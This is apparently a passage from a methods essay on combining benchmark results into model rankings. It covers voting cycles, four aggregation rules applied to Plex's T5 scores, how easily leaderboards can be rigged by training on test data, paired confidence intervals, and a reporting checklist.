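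Majority voting across metrics compares two models without depending on other models, but the results can form a cycle. On formal logic, GPT-4 ranked above Qwen1.5 on two of three metrics, Qwen1.5 ranked above GPT-3.5 on two, and GPT-3.5 ranked above GPT-4 on two. A search over combinations of metrics found at least one such cycle in 51 of 57 subjects, though this doesn't mean that most combinations produce one. In 1,426 of 3,486 combinations of models and metrics, the rankings on every subject had a simple structure that rules out cycles. A suite builder can check for this structure before using majority votes.

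Part of the disagreement between benchmarks may come from how researchers prepare the models. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, fine-tune every model the same way for each benchmark before testing it, and report that rankings then agree better across benchmarks. Plex's fine-tuning already works this way, but a suite that tests models as delivered does not control for differences in preparation.

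### Four rankings from the same scores

Plex's language results show how much the rule matters. The table uses Tran and colleagues' "generalization" scores for the three large T5 models.

| Test set | Unextended baseline | Monte Carlo dropout | Plex |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 0.963 | 0.964 | 0.965 |
| MNLI-mismatched | 0.963 | 0.965 | 0.967 |
| HANS | 0.817 | 0.807 | 0.803 |
| NaLUE | 0.931 | 0.928 | 0.944 |
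| NaLUE-tail | 0.843 | 0.830 | 0.871 |
| WikipediaTalk | 0.886 | 0.906 | 0.890 |
| CivilComments | 0.823 | 0.837 | 0.816 |
| CivilCommentsIdentity | 0.809 | 0.822 | 0.805 |

The next table combines these 24 numbers in four ways. The last row follows *Quo Vadis, Visual In-Context Learning?* (2026), a vision benchmark that averages each model's scores over the datasets in a task, ranks the models on each task, and then averages each model's ranks across tasks. In our table, the tasks are sentence pairs, chatbot requests and toxic comments.

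| Rule | Baseline | Dropout | Plex | First place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 0.8794 | 0.8824 | 0.8826 | Plex |
| Mean rank | 2.25 | 1.88 | 1.88 | Dropout and Plex |
| Mean rank without MNLI-mismatched | 2.14 | 1.86 | 2.00 | Dropout |
| Mean score within each task, then mean rank | 1.67 | 2.00 | 2.33 | Baseline |

Each model can come first, depending on the rule used to combine the results. Plex's lead in mean score is smaller than the rounding error in the published numbers. The tie in mean rank depends on including MNLI-mismatched, which is so similar to MNLI that it counts nearly the same Plex win twice. The last rule puts Plex at the bottom because the baseline's lead of 0.014 on HANS outweighs Plex's leads of 0.002 and 0.004 on the two MNLI sets.

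The rows of the first table are more useful than any of these summaries. Plex is the best choice for chatbot requests and dropout is the best for toxic comments, while the three hardly differ on ordinary sentence pairs.

Someone who still wants a single ranking can reduce the influence of near-duplicate datasets. *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces* (2025) proposes giving less weight to tasks that resemble one another, so that adding a copy of a task doesn't change the result. The method needs a measure of how similar two tasks are, and choosing one brings back some of the judgement the weights were supposed to remove. *BenchBench* (2024), a Python package from Social Foundations of Computation, measures a suite's diversity and how sensitive its ranking is to irrelevant changes.

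### Resistance to gaming

Ranks have an advantage if developers may have trained on the test data. In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) calculated how many datasets a developer would have to train on to bring a given model to the top of a leaderboard, and took the median across all models.

| Rule | BIG-Bench Hard, 24 tasks | MMLU, 57 subjects |
|---|---|---|
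| Mean win rate | 22 | 44.5 |
| Mean score | 13 | 16 |

With a mean score, large gains on a few datasets can make up for mediocre results on the others. A win rate limits how much a developer can gain from each dataset, because a model can't do better than first place. The calculation assumes that training on one dataset doesn't affect results on the others. Training on one exam subject probably helps with related ones, so a developer would likely need to train on fewer datasets than calculated.

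Mean scores are easier than mean ranks to rig by training on test data, so the organizer of a public leaderboard may worry more about them. A researcher comparing a dozen variants of one model may worry more about mean ranks, which are easier to disturb by adding extra models.

### Profiles and users' weights

A profile keeps a separate score for each property and lets users choose the weights. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) describes a profile as a list of a model's losses, one for each criterion, and notes that each choice of weights produces its own ranking of the models. *Vote'n'Rank* (2022) also lets users combine results according to their own preferences.

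The first step is to find any model that is at least as good as another on every property and better on at least one, because it will rank higher than the other under any positive weights. For the remaining pairs, the suite can report the weight at which the order changes, such as the 38% for the mixture of experts. A clinic with thousands of labelled scans, for which adaptation matters little, can then choose the ordinary model, while a laboratory with ten labels per class can choose the mixture.

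Some properties shouldn't be traded off against others. If a clinic can't accept a missed-disease rate above 2% among the scans the model keeps, no gain in few-shot accuracy makes up for a rate of 5%. Models that fail such limits should be excluded before any scores are averaged.

### Sampling error when comparing models

Two models tested on the same items should be compared item by item. Suppose both are about 90% accurate on 10,000 images. Only the first is right on 120 images, and only the second is right on 80, so the first leads by 0.40 percentage points. The standard error of this difference is about √(120 + 80) / 10,000, or 0.14 points, and the 95% interval runs from 0.12 to 0.68. Treating the two accuracies as independent would give a margin of ±0.83 points, and the interval would include zero.

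This interval accounts only for uncertainty from the choice of test images. A second fine-tuning run with another random seed might change the lead by more than 0.4 points, and measuring that variation requires repeated runs.

Rankings need error estimates too. *Benchmark^2* (2026) draws 100 random samples of a benchmark's items, ranks the models on each, and averages Kendall's τ over all pairs of rankings. It calls a value above 0.7 high. But at 0.7, two samples on average order about 15% of model pairs differently, or about seven of the 45 pairs among ten models, so first place can remain uncertain. The share of samples in which each model comes first is easier to understand. A suite should also recompute the ranking with whole datasets left out, because resampling examples within MNLI or CIFAR-10 doesn't show how much the ranking depends on including those datasets.

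### What to report

1. **Scores per property and dataset.** Give the number of metrics behind every average and any weights, and mark datasets that are near-duplicates.
2. **Seeds.** Run each fine-tuning at least three times with different random seeds, show the spread, and state whether the runs share a pretrained checkpoint.
3. **Intervals.** Give them for the differences between models on the same items. For a ranking, report how often each model comes first and what happens when any one dataset or model is left out.
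4. **Tuning data.** Name the data and the metric used to choose settings, temperatures, thresholds and extensions, and the number of settings tried for each method, including the baseline.
5. **Compute.** Report pretraining and fine-tuning separately, along with memory and time per input. The number of weights is not enough, because BatchEnsemble adds few weights but runs some layers several times.
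6. **Individual predictions.** Publish the probabilities and the correct answer for every test item, so that others can apply their own metrics and weights.
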